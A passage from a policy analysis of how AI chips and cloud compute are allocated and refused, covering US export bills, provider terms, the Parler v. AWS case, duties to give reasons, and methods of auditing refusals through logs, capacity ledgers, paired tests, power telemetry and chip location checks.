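The public notice would have made the largest practical difference. A customer that answered the notice and got no chips would have had a dated inquiry, a published offer and a reason to complain to BIS. The ban on better terms abroad would also have been fairly easy to check by comparing contracts. But the bill would not have settled which American customers came first. It expressly barred federal officials from choosing between them, so if Microsoft and a ten-person start-up had both wanted the last 2,000 chips, the seller would have decided.

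### Was there a shortage for the bill to fix?

Supporters argued that American companies should not have to queue behind Chinese ones for chips that American firms designed. Microsoft backed the bill publicly, and The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Amazon's cloud business had done so privately. Both companies stood to gain from the bill, which would have moved them ahead of Chinese competitors for Nvidia's chips. It also offered "trusted" American companies an exemption from some licences for their data centres abroad.

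Nvidia said in September 2025 that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill would restrict competition to solve a problem that did not exist. It also said that month that it had enough H100s and H200s to fill every order without delay. Opponents could also object that the notice period and the 15 business days could together delay a sale by about five weeks, even if no American wanted the chips.

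The claim about older chips may well have been accurate in 2025, but it looks weaker now that H200 rents have risen steeply in 2026, especially with so many of the chips idle in Hong Kong. But high rents do not prove that Nvidia delayed an American order. Buyers may have been unable to find powered data-centre space for more chips, or they may have been happy to rent a model two generations old but unwilling to buy one.

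Nvidia's own statements about the newest chips count against it. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November export rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Kress replied that the backlog of demand for chips such as Vera Rubin would leave total revenue unaffected, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), relaying TechCrunch. If Nvidia can resell every chip that those foreign data centres would have bought, other customers must have been waiting. Some were probably American, but Kress did not say how many.

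The shortage was probably real, but Nvidia's claim still seems unproven for the H200. General evidence on prices and backlogs cannot refute that claim, but it would be refuted if an American order for H200s was delayed while licensed chips went to China.

### What happened to the bill

The Senate passed a version of the GAIN AI Act in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. Congress removed it from the final 2026 defence act amid White House opposition, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). The House's GAIN AI bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

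Lawmakers have since turned to other ways of controlling exports. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that, as of 23 November 2026, a proposed Senate amendment to the 2027 defence bill would ban exports of some of the most powerful chips to countries including China, and that the House version had no comparable provision. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which a House committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January, would give Congress 30 days to block certain licences. Either measure could leave more chips for American buyers, but as Kasanmascheff describes them, neither would give a buyer a right to ask for the chips or a way to show that the seller had passed it over.

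### Country quotas under the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to ration chips by country. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, would have left the United States and 18 close partners without a cap and kept China and other embargoed countries under the existing restrictions. Most other countries would each have had a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Companies with special approval could have exceeded that quota under separate limits.

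Small orders would have fallen outside the country quotas. A company could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. WilmerHale notes that this is more than twice the November 2026 rule's limit of 12 million TPP.

BIS could have checked a country quota by adding up the TPP of every export to that country, but a buyer in Poland or India could not have. The buyer might have signed a contract in March, not knowing how much of the quota was left, and found in June that other companies had used it up. To plan, it would have needed a public running total and a rule for applications already in the queue.

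BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and no buyer ever lost an order because of its quotas. According to Morrison Foerster, the announcement followed protests from industry and from US partners and allies.

### How companies allocate chips themselves

These government rules apply to exports. When two American customers want the same chips, the seller allocates them under its own policy. Companies describe these policies mostly in remarks to investors.

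Huang said on an earnings call in February 2024 that Nvidia tried to allocate chips fairly and to avoid sending them to data centres that were not ready to use them. Readiness is a reasonable criterion, because chips sent to an unready data centre would sit unused. It favours companies that already have buildings and power, and it could be checked against construction and electricity records. Nobody can check whether Nvidia allocates chips fairly until it says what "fairly" means. It might mean first come, first served, equal percentages of each order, or more for customers who order every year.

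Jonathan Ross, who then ran the rival chip company Groq, told The Wall Street Journal in early 2024 that buyers feared Nvidia would take longer to deliver if it learned they were also buying elsewhere. Ross had an interest in saying so and produced no documents. But a customer could not tell whether a late delivery was a penalty or the result of a shortage. Nvidia also owns shares in some of its customers, including CoreWeave, which gives it a reason to favour them, whether or not it does.

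Microsoft has been more specific about how it allocates GPUs in its cloud. On an earnings call in January 2026, its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that new GPUs went first to the company's own Copilot products, then to its research teams, and that Azure customers got the remainder. She said Azure would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters. The later report that Copilot came before Azure customers is consistent with this order. But Hood was explaining a growth rate to shareholders, and Microsoft had not promised Azure customers that it would keep to the order. It could change the order without telling them.

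### What the FTC found about cloud and AI partnerships

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has seen more of the private terms than most outsiders. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. A year later its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

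The staff found that the developers received large amounts of computing capacity, some of it at a discount. In return, the cloud companies obtained rights such as a share of revenue, and the developers committed to spending much of the investment on their partner's cloud. Some of Amazon's investment in Anthropic, for example, would return to Amazon as payment for computing. The partnerships also gave cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information about developers whose models competed with their own.

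FTC staff warned that such arrangements could make it harder for other AI developers to get computing resources. They did not find that a particular start-up had lost its place to OpenAI or Anthropic, or conclude that the partnerships were illegal. A study of partnership contracts can show that a partner had preferential terms, but not which customer went without chips because of them. To establish that a start-up had lost its place, staff would have needed each provider's records of the requests it turned down, with dates and quantities, and of the capacity it gave its partner in the same weeks.

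## What is a refused customer owed, and what may stay secret?

A start-up that asks a provider for 2,000 chips and gets none usually has no right to know why. Most terms of service cover existing customers, and even they may get only a short notice that their service has stopped. Laws in other fields require reasons for a refusal, and parts of them would suit compute well. But some refusals are based on suspicions that a provider has good reason not to explain in full.

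### What current contracts promise

TensorDock, a marketplace for rented GPUs, is unusually open about its power to refuse. Its *Terms of Service (TOS)* (2024) treat an order as an offer that the company may reject "for any reason". The customer cannot withdraw the offer, but TensorDock is not bound until it has confirmed the order and received the first payment. A refused customer with a complaint would normally have to take it to arbitration. Each side would need the other's consent to reveal that the arbitration had happened, so customers with the same complaint might never hear of one another. TensorDock also caps its liability at the larger of $100 and the amount the customer prepaid for that order.

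An applicant elsewhere has no contract to enforce, so it is in much the same position even if the provider's terms don't mention refusals. US civil-rights law forbids refusing a contract because of race, but the applicant would need evidence of the real reason for the refusal.

Existing customers have more protection. The customer agreement published by AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, allows it to suspend a customer immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that a listed ground applies, such as a security risk, possible fraud, unpaid bills or material breach. AWS can also end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. These clauses require AWS to notify the customer, but not to share the evidence behind its decision. Under its *Project suspension guidelines*, Google Cloud similarly promises to email project owners when it suspends a project for breaking its terms.

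Smaller providers' terms vary. San Francisco Compute's *Terms of Service* (2024) let the company cut off a customer without notice "for any reason whatsoever". The 2025 version instead lists grounds for immediate suspension and otherwise promises ten days' notice before the company ends service. A customer halfway through a 90-day training run would have ten days to save its model and find chips elsewhere. Anyscale, which sells a platform for running AI software, can still suspend service "with or without cause, and with or without notice", according to ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms.

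CoreWeave's contracts suggest that providers can explain a suspension when a customer is important enough to insist on it. Under its public *Terms of Service* (2022), CoreWeave may suspend reserved capacity as soon as it discovers a material violation. Its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI allows suspension only on a few grounds, such as a court injunction, a regulator's binding demand or agreed maintenance. CoreWeave must then notify OpenAI immediately and hand over all the information it has about the cause, unless the law forbids it. It must also help OpenAI challenge a law-enforcement order.

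A matching service run by Nvidia could make it easier to detect refusals based on a customer's identity. Under the *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions*, a provider learns who the customer is only after it formally accepts the request. Acceptance does not create a contract, so the provider can still back out once it knows the name. If five providers accepted the start-up's request and then dropped it, the start-up could reasonably suspect that they did so because of its identity rather than a shortage.

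### What the court examined in Parler v. Amazon Web Services

Parler, a social network popular with US conservatives, had used AWS since 2018. On 9 January 2021, three days after the riot at the US Capitol, AWS told Parler by email that it would suspend the account the following night. AWS's stated reason was that Parler had no effective way of dealing with posts that encouraged violence. Parler went offline overnight on 10 January and asked a federal court in Seattle to make AWS restore the service while the case continued.

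The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) rejected Parler's request for a preliminary injunction against AWS ten days after Parler filed it. Parler had to show that it would probably win the case, that it would probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that fairness between the two companies and the public interest favoured an order. A weaker case could have been enough if it raised serious questions and Parler stood to suffer far more than AWS.

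Parler's contract claim relied on a clause that gave either side 30 days to fix a material breach. But the next clause let AWS end the agreement immediately whenever it had the right to suspend service, and any breach gave it that right. Parler did not deny that some of its users' posts broke AWS's rules. The current AWS agreement allows immediate termination in fewer cases, but AWS could still immediately suspend a customer in Parler's position.

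Parler also claimed that AWS had conspired to help Twitter, which carried similar posts and stayed online. An AWS executive swore that, as far as the executive knew, the two companies had never discussed Parler, and that AWS did not yet host Twitter's main service. The comparison therefore failed, since AWS could not have cut off a service it did not host. A third claim, that AWS had interfered with Parler's business, failed for lack of evidence that AWS had acted improperly.

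Parler said the suspension threatened it with extinction. The judge accepted that such harm might be irreparable but made no finding, and noted Parler's admission that damages could compensate for much of it. A start-up that lost its place in a data centre would face the same difficulty, because a court has less reason to order the provider to supply chips if money can make up for the delay.

Parler sought the injunction before discovery, when each side must hand over documents. The judge had Parler's allegations and AWS's sworn statements, but not AWS's records of how it had treated other customers with similar content. The order, which did not dismiss the claims, is therefore poor evidence of whether AWS applied its rules consistently, but it shows how little a customer can prove in ten days. Parler at least had a contract and an email stating the reason, while a refused applicant may have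 neither.

### Existing duties to give reasons

| Duty | Deadline | What the answer must contain |
|---|---|---|
| US credit law: Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Generally 30 days after a completed application | The specific main reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them |
| US defence production rules: Defense Priorities and Allocations System | 15 working days for most priority orders, 10 for the highest priority | Reasons for the rejection, in writing or electronically |
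| US export licensing: BIS notice of intent to deny | Before the denial becomes final | The legal basis and, where security and foreign policy allow, the specific considerations |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 17 | No later than the start of the restriction | The facts, the legal or contractual ground, and how to challenge the decision |

Credit law is the most useful model for a refused applicant, because it protects people who never became customers. A lender cannot just cite its internal policy or say the applicant missed a qualifying score, but it does not have to explain how each factor counted against the applicant. A business with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them within 60 days of hearing about the refusal.

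A compute version should keep the ban on vague answers such as "you do not meet our policy." It should also copy the rule that a lender who receives an incomplete application must either decide on it or tell the applicant what is missing. A compliance officer could then no longer tell the sales team to let the start-up's request lapse.

**The defence production rules** apply to orders that the US government has given priority. Suppliers must generally accept these orders and fill them before others. A supplier that cannot meet the requested date must offer to accept the order for the earliest date it can deliver. If an accepted order is going to be late, the supplier must tell the customer immediately and explain why. The rules give ordinary commercial buyers no such rights. The main powers behind the rules lapse unless Congress renews them.

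The duty to offer a date would help the start-up more than a general explanation of the shortage. An offer of "No chips on 1 March, but 2,000 from 10 May" would give it a place in a queue. If the provider later gave those chips to somebody else, the start-up could cite the written offer in a complaint. A provider that offered no date would have to say whether it was refusing the customer altogether.

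An applicant for an **export licence** can try to change a denial before it becomes final. BIS sends the applicant a notice stating what changes to the application, if any, might make it reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond. The denial becomes final on the 45th day after the notice unless BIS has told the applicant of a different decision. The applicant then has 45 days to appeal a final denial. But the applicant is usually the exporter, and the foreign data centre and its customers have no right to the notice, even if their ownership caused the problem.

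Compute customers would benefit from a chance to reply before being refused, but 20 days is too long if the provider has to hold the chips. At the late-November index price for a B300, keeping 2,000 of them idle for 20 days would cost about $6.9 million, and five days would cost $1.7 million. A provider could ask its questions while another customer was still using the chips, or require a deposit for holding them.

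Article 17 of the **Digital Services Act** applies to hosting services, which store information at a customer's request, and the Act's recitals name cloud computing as an example. A provider that suspends a customer for storing content that is illegal or breaks the provider's terms must give the customer a statement of reasons. The statement must disclose any use of automated tools in the decision, a requirement that would be worth copying for customer screening.

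However, Article 17 would rarely help the start-up. It covers restrictions imposed because of information the customer has provided for storage, so it probably doesn't cover a refusal over ownership, credit or a shortage. A new applicant also hasn't stored anything yet. The Act's internal complaints procedure covers only online platforms, and a cloud service that only supplies the infrastructure behind a website is generally not one.

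### Why a provider may need to keep reasons secret

A detailed reason for refusal can help a dishonest customer try again. If a front company learns that it was refused because of one investor, it can replace that investor and apply to another provider. It could also submit several applications with different ownership structures and compare the answers. And if only an intelligence agency knew about a hidden link, mentioning the link could expose the agency's source.

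US banks commit a crime if they knowingly tell a customer that they have reported its transactions to the Treasury as suspicious. The ban covers the report and anything that would reveal its existence, but not the underlying facts, so a bank could lawfully tell a customer that it had been unable to verify an owner. Many banks prefer to say nothing, because a customer might take even a careful explanation as a hint. The ban applies to cloud providers only if they are also financial institutions of the kind it covers.

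Another, less admirable reason for providers to stay silent is that a written explanation can become evidence in a lawsuit. This may explain their caution, but it does not justify secrecy.

Even national security does not always justify withholding all the evidence behind a decision. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, to sell wind-farm projects near a US Navy site. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that Ralls should have been able to see and answer the unclassified evidence, though not the classified evidence. The ruling rested on a constitutional duty that binds the government, not private providers, but a provider could also withhold only the evidence that needs protection and let the refused customer see and answer the rest.

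### How the alternatives to full secrecy would work

Suppose a US provider has 2,000 free chips but refuses the London start-up. Its compliance officer knows that the Hong Kong fund owns 10% of the start-up, and has discovered that an investor in the British Virgin Islands owns another 20%. The fund and the investor share a director. She suspects that a company in Shenzhen controls both and, through them, the start-up. She may be right, or the director may work for an agency that supplies directors to hundreds of unrelated companies.

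The provider could give the category of reason, such as "We could not establish who controls your company." An innocent start-up could then send its shareholder agreements and voting records, although it might not guess that a shared director had led to the refusal. If the officer is right, the people in Shenzhen learn that they may have been found out, but they would probably suspect that after any refusal. The category has to be this narrow because "compliance reasons" could mean anything from credit to a banned use, which would give the start-up nothing to correct.

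The provider would have to tell the start-up immediately that it had refused the request, but it could name the investor later, perhaps after 90 days, when investigators had had time to trace the investor's money. By then the start-up would have missed the whole rental period, though it could correct the record before asking again. Delay works well when a suspect might move money or destroy evidence, but badly when the reason would reveal a source or detection method that has to stay secret for years.

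A third approach is to give the full reasons only to an independent reviewer. The reviewer could look up the shared director, find that this person holds 300 other directorships, and send the case back within days. The Shenzhen company would learn nothing. But the reviewer would see only the provider's file, which might not show that the Hong Kong fund had sold its stake last year, something the start-up could have pointed out straight away. The reviewer should therefore ask the start-up about all its investors, without revealing which of them mattered.

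British courts have dealt with a harder version of this problem. In some security cases, a lawyer called a special advocate can see secret evidence but normally cannot discuss it with the person affected. Some of these cases involved control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements and contacts. The House of Lords ruled in 2009 that people under these orders must know enough about the allegations to give their advocate effective instructions. Knowing the narrow category would let the start-up do the same.

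Finally, the provider could publish the number of refusals on each ground. It might report that it refused 60 requests in a quarter, 14 of them over ownership, and that reviewers overturned nine of those 14. This would not get the start-up its chips, but it would show that the ownership check was unreliable. A front company would learn little from the totals unless they were very small. If a provider had only one ownership refusal in a quarter, the total would confirm to that applicant why it was refused, so small providers might need to report annually. The totals would also miss any ownership refusal recorded as a shortage.

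A narrow category and a quick independent review would protect an innocent start-up fairly well without weakening security much. Details released later would mostly help with its next application, and published totals would help outsiders judge the provider. Neither could replace an answer given while the chips were still available.

### How cautious banks turned away lawful customers

Some banks have responded to their duty to watch for criminals by dropping whole groups of customers instead of assessing each one, a practice known as de-risking. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts over money-laundering risk between 2014 and 2016. Some of those closures were presumably justified, so the figure doesn't measure how often banks closed accounts by mistake.

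Evidence about lawful customers comes partly from charities. A 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network, which represents non-profits, found that about two-thirds of US non-profits working abroad had trouble with banking. Most problems were delays, higher fees or extra paperwork, and only about 6% reported closed accounts. The US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking found that small money-transfer companies and some foreign banks were also badly affected. It named profitability as the main reason for de-risking, since checking a small customer can cost a bank more than it earns from that customer. A provider might make the same calculation about a start-up with complicated ownership. The presumption of knowledge in the November export rule gives the start-up's suppliers another reason for caution.

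Even if a check is fairly accurate, most of the customers it flags can be honest. Suppose 1,000 companies apply for compute and five are fronts for companies the provider must refuse. The check detects four of the five and wrongly flags 5% of the other 995, or about 50. A provider that refused everyone it flagged would turn away about 12 honest customers for each front it stopped. It would have to ask more questions to tell them apart, and honest customers could answer those questions much better if they knew why they were flagged.

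US policy since 2025 has concentrated on political bias. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "politicized or unlawful debanking", which directed regulators to stop using reputation risk, the danger that a customer will embarrass a bank, in their supervision. In December the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published preliminary findings that the nine largest had restricted or given extra scrutiny to lawful businesses, including oil companies, gun makers and crypto firms, between 2020 and 2023. In 2026 the Comptroller's office and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, finalised a rule barring their examiners from using reputation risk, and the Federal Reserve proposed a similar one.

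These measures may help customers whom banks dropped because of their politics or industry. They do less for a charity whose transfers cost too much to check, and they give no customer a general right to a reason. A bank that wants to drop an unpopular customer could record money-laundering risk as its reason. A rule that banned compute providers from refusing their competitors would have the same weakness unless somebody could examine the providers' reasons.

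Under most UK payment-account contracts signed since 28 April 2026, a bank that closes the account must give the customer at least 90 days' notice and a specific explanation, with exceptions for cases such as suspected serious crime. That notice period would not suit compute, where the whole rental may last only 90 days. But the duty to explain could work with a much shorter deadline, provided the exception for suspected crime did not cover every doubt about who owns a customer.

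## What evidence would show whether the terms were applied?

Suppose a provider has published its order of priority and its grounds for refusal, and has promised to explain every refusal. The start-up that asked for 2,000 chips for 90 days from 1 March still gets an email saying there is no capacity. An auditor could check whether the provider had followed its terms by reading its files, counting its chips, sending it test customers or measuring what its machines were doing. The provider could fairly easily mislead an auditor who used only one of these methods, but would find it much harder to keep the results of all four consistent with a false account.

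### Sampling the decision log

A decision log records every request for compute, with the outcome, the date, the rule applied and the person responsible. The start-up's entry might show a request on 1 February and a refusal on 10 February for lack of capacity, decided by a named sales manager. The auditor would compare the entry with the published terms and then with supporting documents, such as the emails and the contract of whichever customer got the chips.

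A large provider may refuse thousands of requests a year, so the auditor would read a random sample. Suppose 2% of refusals broke the terms. The chance that a randomly chosen file is in order is then 0.98, and the chance that *n* files are all in order is 0.98ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one breach, the auditor needs 0.98ⁿ to be no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3, so 149 files.

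The number of files an auditor needs to read depends little on the size of the log. The auditor needs about 138 if the provider refused 1,000 requests, and about 149 if it refused 10,000 or 100,000. If the provider refused only 60 in a quarter, the auditor can read them all.

If none of the 149 sampled refusal files shows a breach, the provider may still have broken its terms, but probably in fewer than 2% of refusals. If the provider broke its terms in 0.5% of refusals, a sample of this size would have only a 53% chance of including a breach. Raising that chance to 95% would take 598 files.

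A random sample can also miss unfair treatment of a small group. Suppose a provider refused 5,000 requests, and 50 of them came from AI companies that compete with its own chatbot. If all 50 refusals were improper, the overall breach rate would be only 1%, and a sample of 149 would have a 22% chance of including none of them. An auditor who suspects favouritism should read all 50 of these refusals as well as the random sample. The sample should also include accepted requests, because a customer that jumped the queue will appear among the acceptances.

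All of this assumes that the provider logs every refusal. Suppose a provider turns away 1,000 customers in a year and logs 900 of the refusals, all of which follow the terms. Sales managers turn away the other 100 by telephone or never reply to them, and all 100 of these refusals break the terms. The true breach rate is 10%, but an auditor who reads 149 log entries will find no breaches, and reading all 900 would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong result.

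To find requests missing from the log, the auditor has to start with other sources, such as the sales team's inbox, web forms, calendars and telephone records, and check whether the requests found there were logged. If 20 out of 200 requests picked at random from these sources have no log entry, about a tenth of all the requests in them are missing from the log.

The published terms can help by defining what counts as a request and a refusal. For example, a request could be any written enquiry that states a quantity and dates, and a refusal could include ten working days of silence. The log would then list the start-up as a refused customer even if nobody had answered its email. But a founder who telephoned, heard that it was not worth applying and never wrote would still leave almost no record.

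### Testing a claim of "no capacity"

Even a complete log may contain excuses. An auditor can test the most convenient one with a capacity ledger, a daily account of how many chips of each type the provider had installed, who had reserved them, and how many were in use or idle. Suppose the ledger for 1 March looked like this:

| Assigned to | Chips | In use | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers with reservations | 13,000 | 11,200 | 1,800 |
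| On-demand customers | 1,900 | 1,900 | 0 |
| The provider's own products | 3,000 | 1,600 | 1,400 |
| Nobody, because the chips need repair | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Nobody, and the chips work | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| **Total installed** | **20,000** | **14,700** | **5,300** |

The provider had 5,300 idle chips, more than twice as many as the start-up wanted, but its email may still have been accurate. Of those chips, 600 were broken, and customers had paid for another 1,800 and could start using them at any moment. The remaining 2,900 included 1,500 unassigned chips and 1,400 that the provider was holding for its own products.

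The provider's order of priority therefore determines whether it had 2,000 chips to offer. If its own products had to wait in the same queue as customers, it had 2,900 and should have accepted the request. If the terms let it reserve 3,000 chips for itself, it had only 1,500, which it could have offered to the start-up. If the terms also promised partial offers, the provider broke them with its email.

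The auditor also has to check the days after 1 March, because the start-up wanted the chips for 90 days and the provider needed at least 2,000 free on every one of them. If another customer had already reserved 1,500 of the 2,900 from 20 March, the provider could not have accepted the whole request. The 2,900 chips might also have been in several buildings, which would have made them much less useful for a single training run.

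The provider made its decision on 10 February, so the auditor needs to know which chips it then expected to be free on 1 March. If a customer unexpectedly cancelled on 25 February, the provider would have had chips free on 1 March that it could not have promised on 10 February. The ledger should therefore keep every old version of the bookings. The auditor could also use those versions to check whether a bigger customer that asked on 8 February received chips that were free when the start-up asked a week earlier.

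The ledger is fairly hard to falsify because most of its figures should match somebody else's records. Chip sellers have invoices and serial numbers for the 20,000 installed chips, and the auditor can count the chips in the building. Customers have contracts for the 13,000 reserved chips. An auditor could check a chip seller's stock, production and order book the same way to test its certification that exports do not delay American orders.

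The provider's own reservations are the hardest to check, because no outside customer has a matching contract. A manager could reserve 1,400 chips for the company's chatbot on the afternoon the start-up asks for them. The terms could require the provider to date its internal reservations and release any chips that stay idle for a week. The provider might then run pointless work on the chips, but it would have to pay for the electricity, and the auditor could question the jobs on record.

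### Paired tests

In a paired test, two applicants who differ in only one respect approach the same company, and the tester compares how it treats them. Housing researchers have used the method for decades. For a study that the US Department of Housing and Urban Development published in 2013, the Urban Institute, a research organisation, ran more than 8,000 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas.

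Each pair matched a white tester with a Black, Hispanic or Asian tester of the same sex and about the same age. They posed as equally qualified customers for the same advertised home, contacted the agent separately, and recorded what happened without comparing notes. Agents were about as willing to meet minority testers as white ones, but they mentioned roughly 11% fewer homes to Black renters than to white renters, 12% fewer to Hispanic renters and 10% fewer to Asian renters. Among buyers, agents mentioned about 17% fewer homes to Black testers than to white testers, while Hispanic testers fared about as well as white ones.

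Most of these testers would have had no reason to complain, because the agent had met them and shown them something, and only the comparison revealed the difference. A compute provider could similarly offer a disfavoured customer a later date, fewer chips or a larger deposit, so testers should record the whole offer, not just whether the provider said yes.

An auditor could test whether a provider follows its published terms by having two small companies each ask for 16 chips for a week. The companies are alike except that one sells a product that competes with the provider's chatbot, which should not matter under the terms. The auditor runs the test with 40 such pairs and chooses at random which company in each pair asks first, because the first might get the last available chips.

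In 28 pairs, both companies get the same answer. In the other 12, the provider treats them differently, and 10 of those 12 favour the company that does not compete with it. If the provider were ignoring the difference, each of the 12 would be like a coin toss. The chance of at least 10 heads in 12 tosses is

(66 + 12 + 1) ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.019.

An equally uneven split in favour of competitors would also have been notable, so the usual practice is to double the figure. This gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.04, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 26 tries.

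That is fairly good evidence of unequal treatment, but it is fragile. If one of the 10 had gone the other way, the split would have been 9 to 3 and the p-value about 0.15. An auditor who tested 20 fair providers to a 5% standard could also expect up to one false alarm. Before accusing anyone, the auditor should run more pairs or look up the 12 decisions in the log.

Paired tests also help to find missing entries, since the auditor knows exactly what the testers asked for and when. If the log contains only 72 of their 80 requests, about a tenth of small requests go unrecorded. The testers also note every telephone call and unanswered email, so paired tests are probably the best way to detect the silent refusals that a sample of files would miss.

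The method is harder to use for compute than for housing. A housing tester can invent a salary, but a company facing a KYC check needs real owners, a real registration and a bank account. Giving false details could break the provider's terms and possibly the law. The auditor would need real companies as partners, or a regulator's permission to create test companies. If the provider rents small numbers of chips through a website, the test may also measure its screening software more than its sales staff.

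Paired tests do not work for the largest contracts. Even the start-up's order would cost about $31 million at the late-November B300 price, and a provider would want to see its financing and meet its founders. In a year, a provider may negotiate only a few contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, each on its own terms. An auditor could not have presented SpaceX with a second buyer comparable to Anthropic.

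An auditor would also have too few paired negotiations over large contracts for a statistical test. Even if the auditor could arrange five pairs, and all five favoured the same type of customer, the p-value would be 2 ÷ 32, or about 0.06. Even a unanimous result needs at least six pairs with differing outcomes to fall below 0.05. For large contracts, the auditor has to read the negotiation files, check the ledger and ask executives why they chose one customer over another.

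### What meters can measure

Some access terms depend on what a customer does with the chips. A provider can learn much of this without reading the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues found that providers already record chip-hours for billing, and power consumption and network traffic for maintenance. Some also record how hard each chip is working. A customer can hardly alter the billing records, but it could change how its software runs to make the other measurements less informative, though this would probably slow the software down.

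Large training runs tend to be recognisable because thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data with one another in regular ways, while little traffic goes to or from the internet. A model that serves the public has to exchange data with its users. Several studies in 2026 tested how well a computer could distinguish training from serving users.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used software to distinguish training from other work. It relied on nine basic readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, the software was 98.2% accurate. It wrongly labelled about 3% of the other work as training and was less reliable against some deliberately disguised training.

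Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that even a 5% error rate might be too high if providers reported customers to a regulator on that basis. The newer error rates are lower but could still cause many false reports. If 50 of a provider's 1,000 jobs were training, Rahman and Tajdari's software would catch about 49 of them but also wrongly flag about 29 other jobs, so a flag is a reason to question the customer but not to cut off its access.

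The readings are also only as trustworthy as the company that collects them. A provider can use its own readings to catch a dishonest customer, but an auditor checking the provider can't rely on them, because the provider controls the software that reads the chips and could send false or old figures. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they separated training, the running of finished models and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for AI models their software had not seen. An auditor could own the probe, but would need physical access to the machines, and the study used only one chip.

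A meter for a whole building would be much easier to install. In a large training run, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. However, the study used simulated power data, and other jobs with a similar rhythm could also trigger the alarm.

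Meters on the chips could also count usage. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters that would record clock cycles or a similar measure of activity. They would help only if the provider could not tamper with them.

These methods could help a provider that has to refuse large training runs notice one that a customer had described as a public chatbot service. They would help less with the November export rule's exclusion for recommender systems, because the studies measured how well software separates training from other work, not one kind of training from another. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that even training and use may become harder to distinguish as their computing patterns converge.

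Power meters can also help check the capacity ledger. If the provider claims that its chatbot was using all 3,000 of its reserved chips on 1 March, low power use that day could show that many were idle.

Usage meters cannot show whether a provider refused a request, because a refusal leaves no use to record. If a provider turns away a start-up and rents the chips to another customer, its meters show the same thing as if the start-up had never asked. If the chips stay idle, the meters can show that there was spare capacity but not that anyone wanted it. Checking refusals therefore requires a record of requests, however accurate the meters become.

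### What location checks add

An export rule may allow a chip to go to Singapore but not to China. A server in Singapore can help check that the chip has stayed there by sending it a message over the internet and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, takes at least about 26 milliseconds. A genuine reply within two milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 200 kilometres from the server. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because congestion could have delayed it. The check also has to confirm the chip's identity, or a different chip nearby could be used to send the reply.

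CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the best system would combine such messages with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. CSET expects the cost to be feasible but not trivial, and thinks people have paid too little attention to the method's serious limitations. The location is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which attributes the figure to CSET. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but perhaps not from Johor Bahru, a Malaysian city less than 20 miles from central Singapore.

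Nvidia has begun to use location checks itself. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool would let Nvidia verify the identity and location of chips during BIS inspections, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery but has not announced penalties for customers that fail to comply. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, possibly less than half the number SpaceX has in Colossus 1.

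The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of check on exported chips. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a version that did not require location tracking or remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the bill would accept site inspections, sworn statements from companies or location signals. Inspections and location signals can provide evidence against a company's claims, whereas a sworn statement is only the company's own certification.

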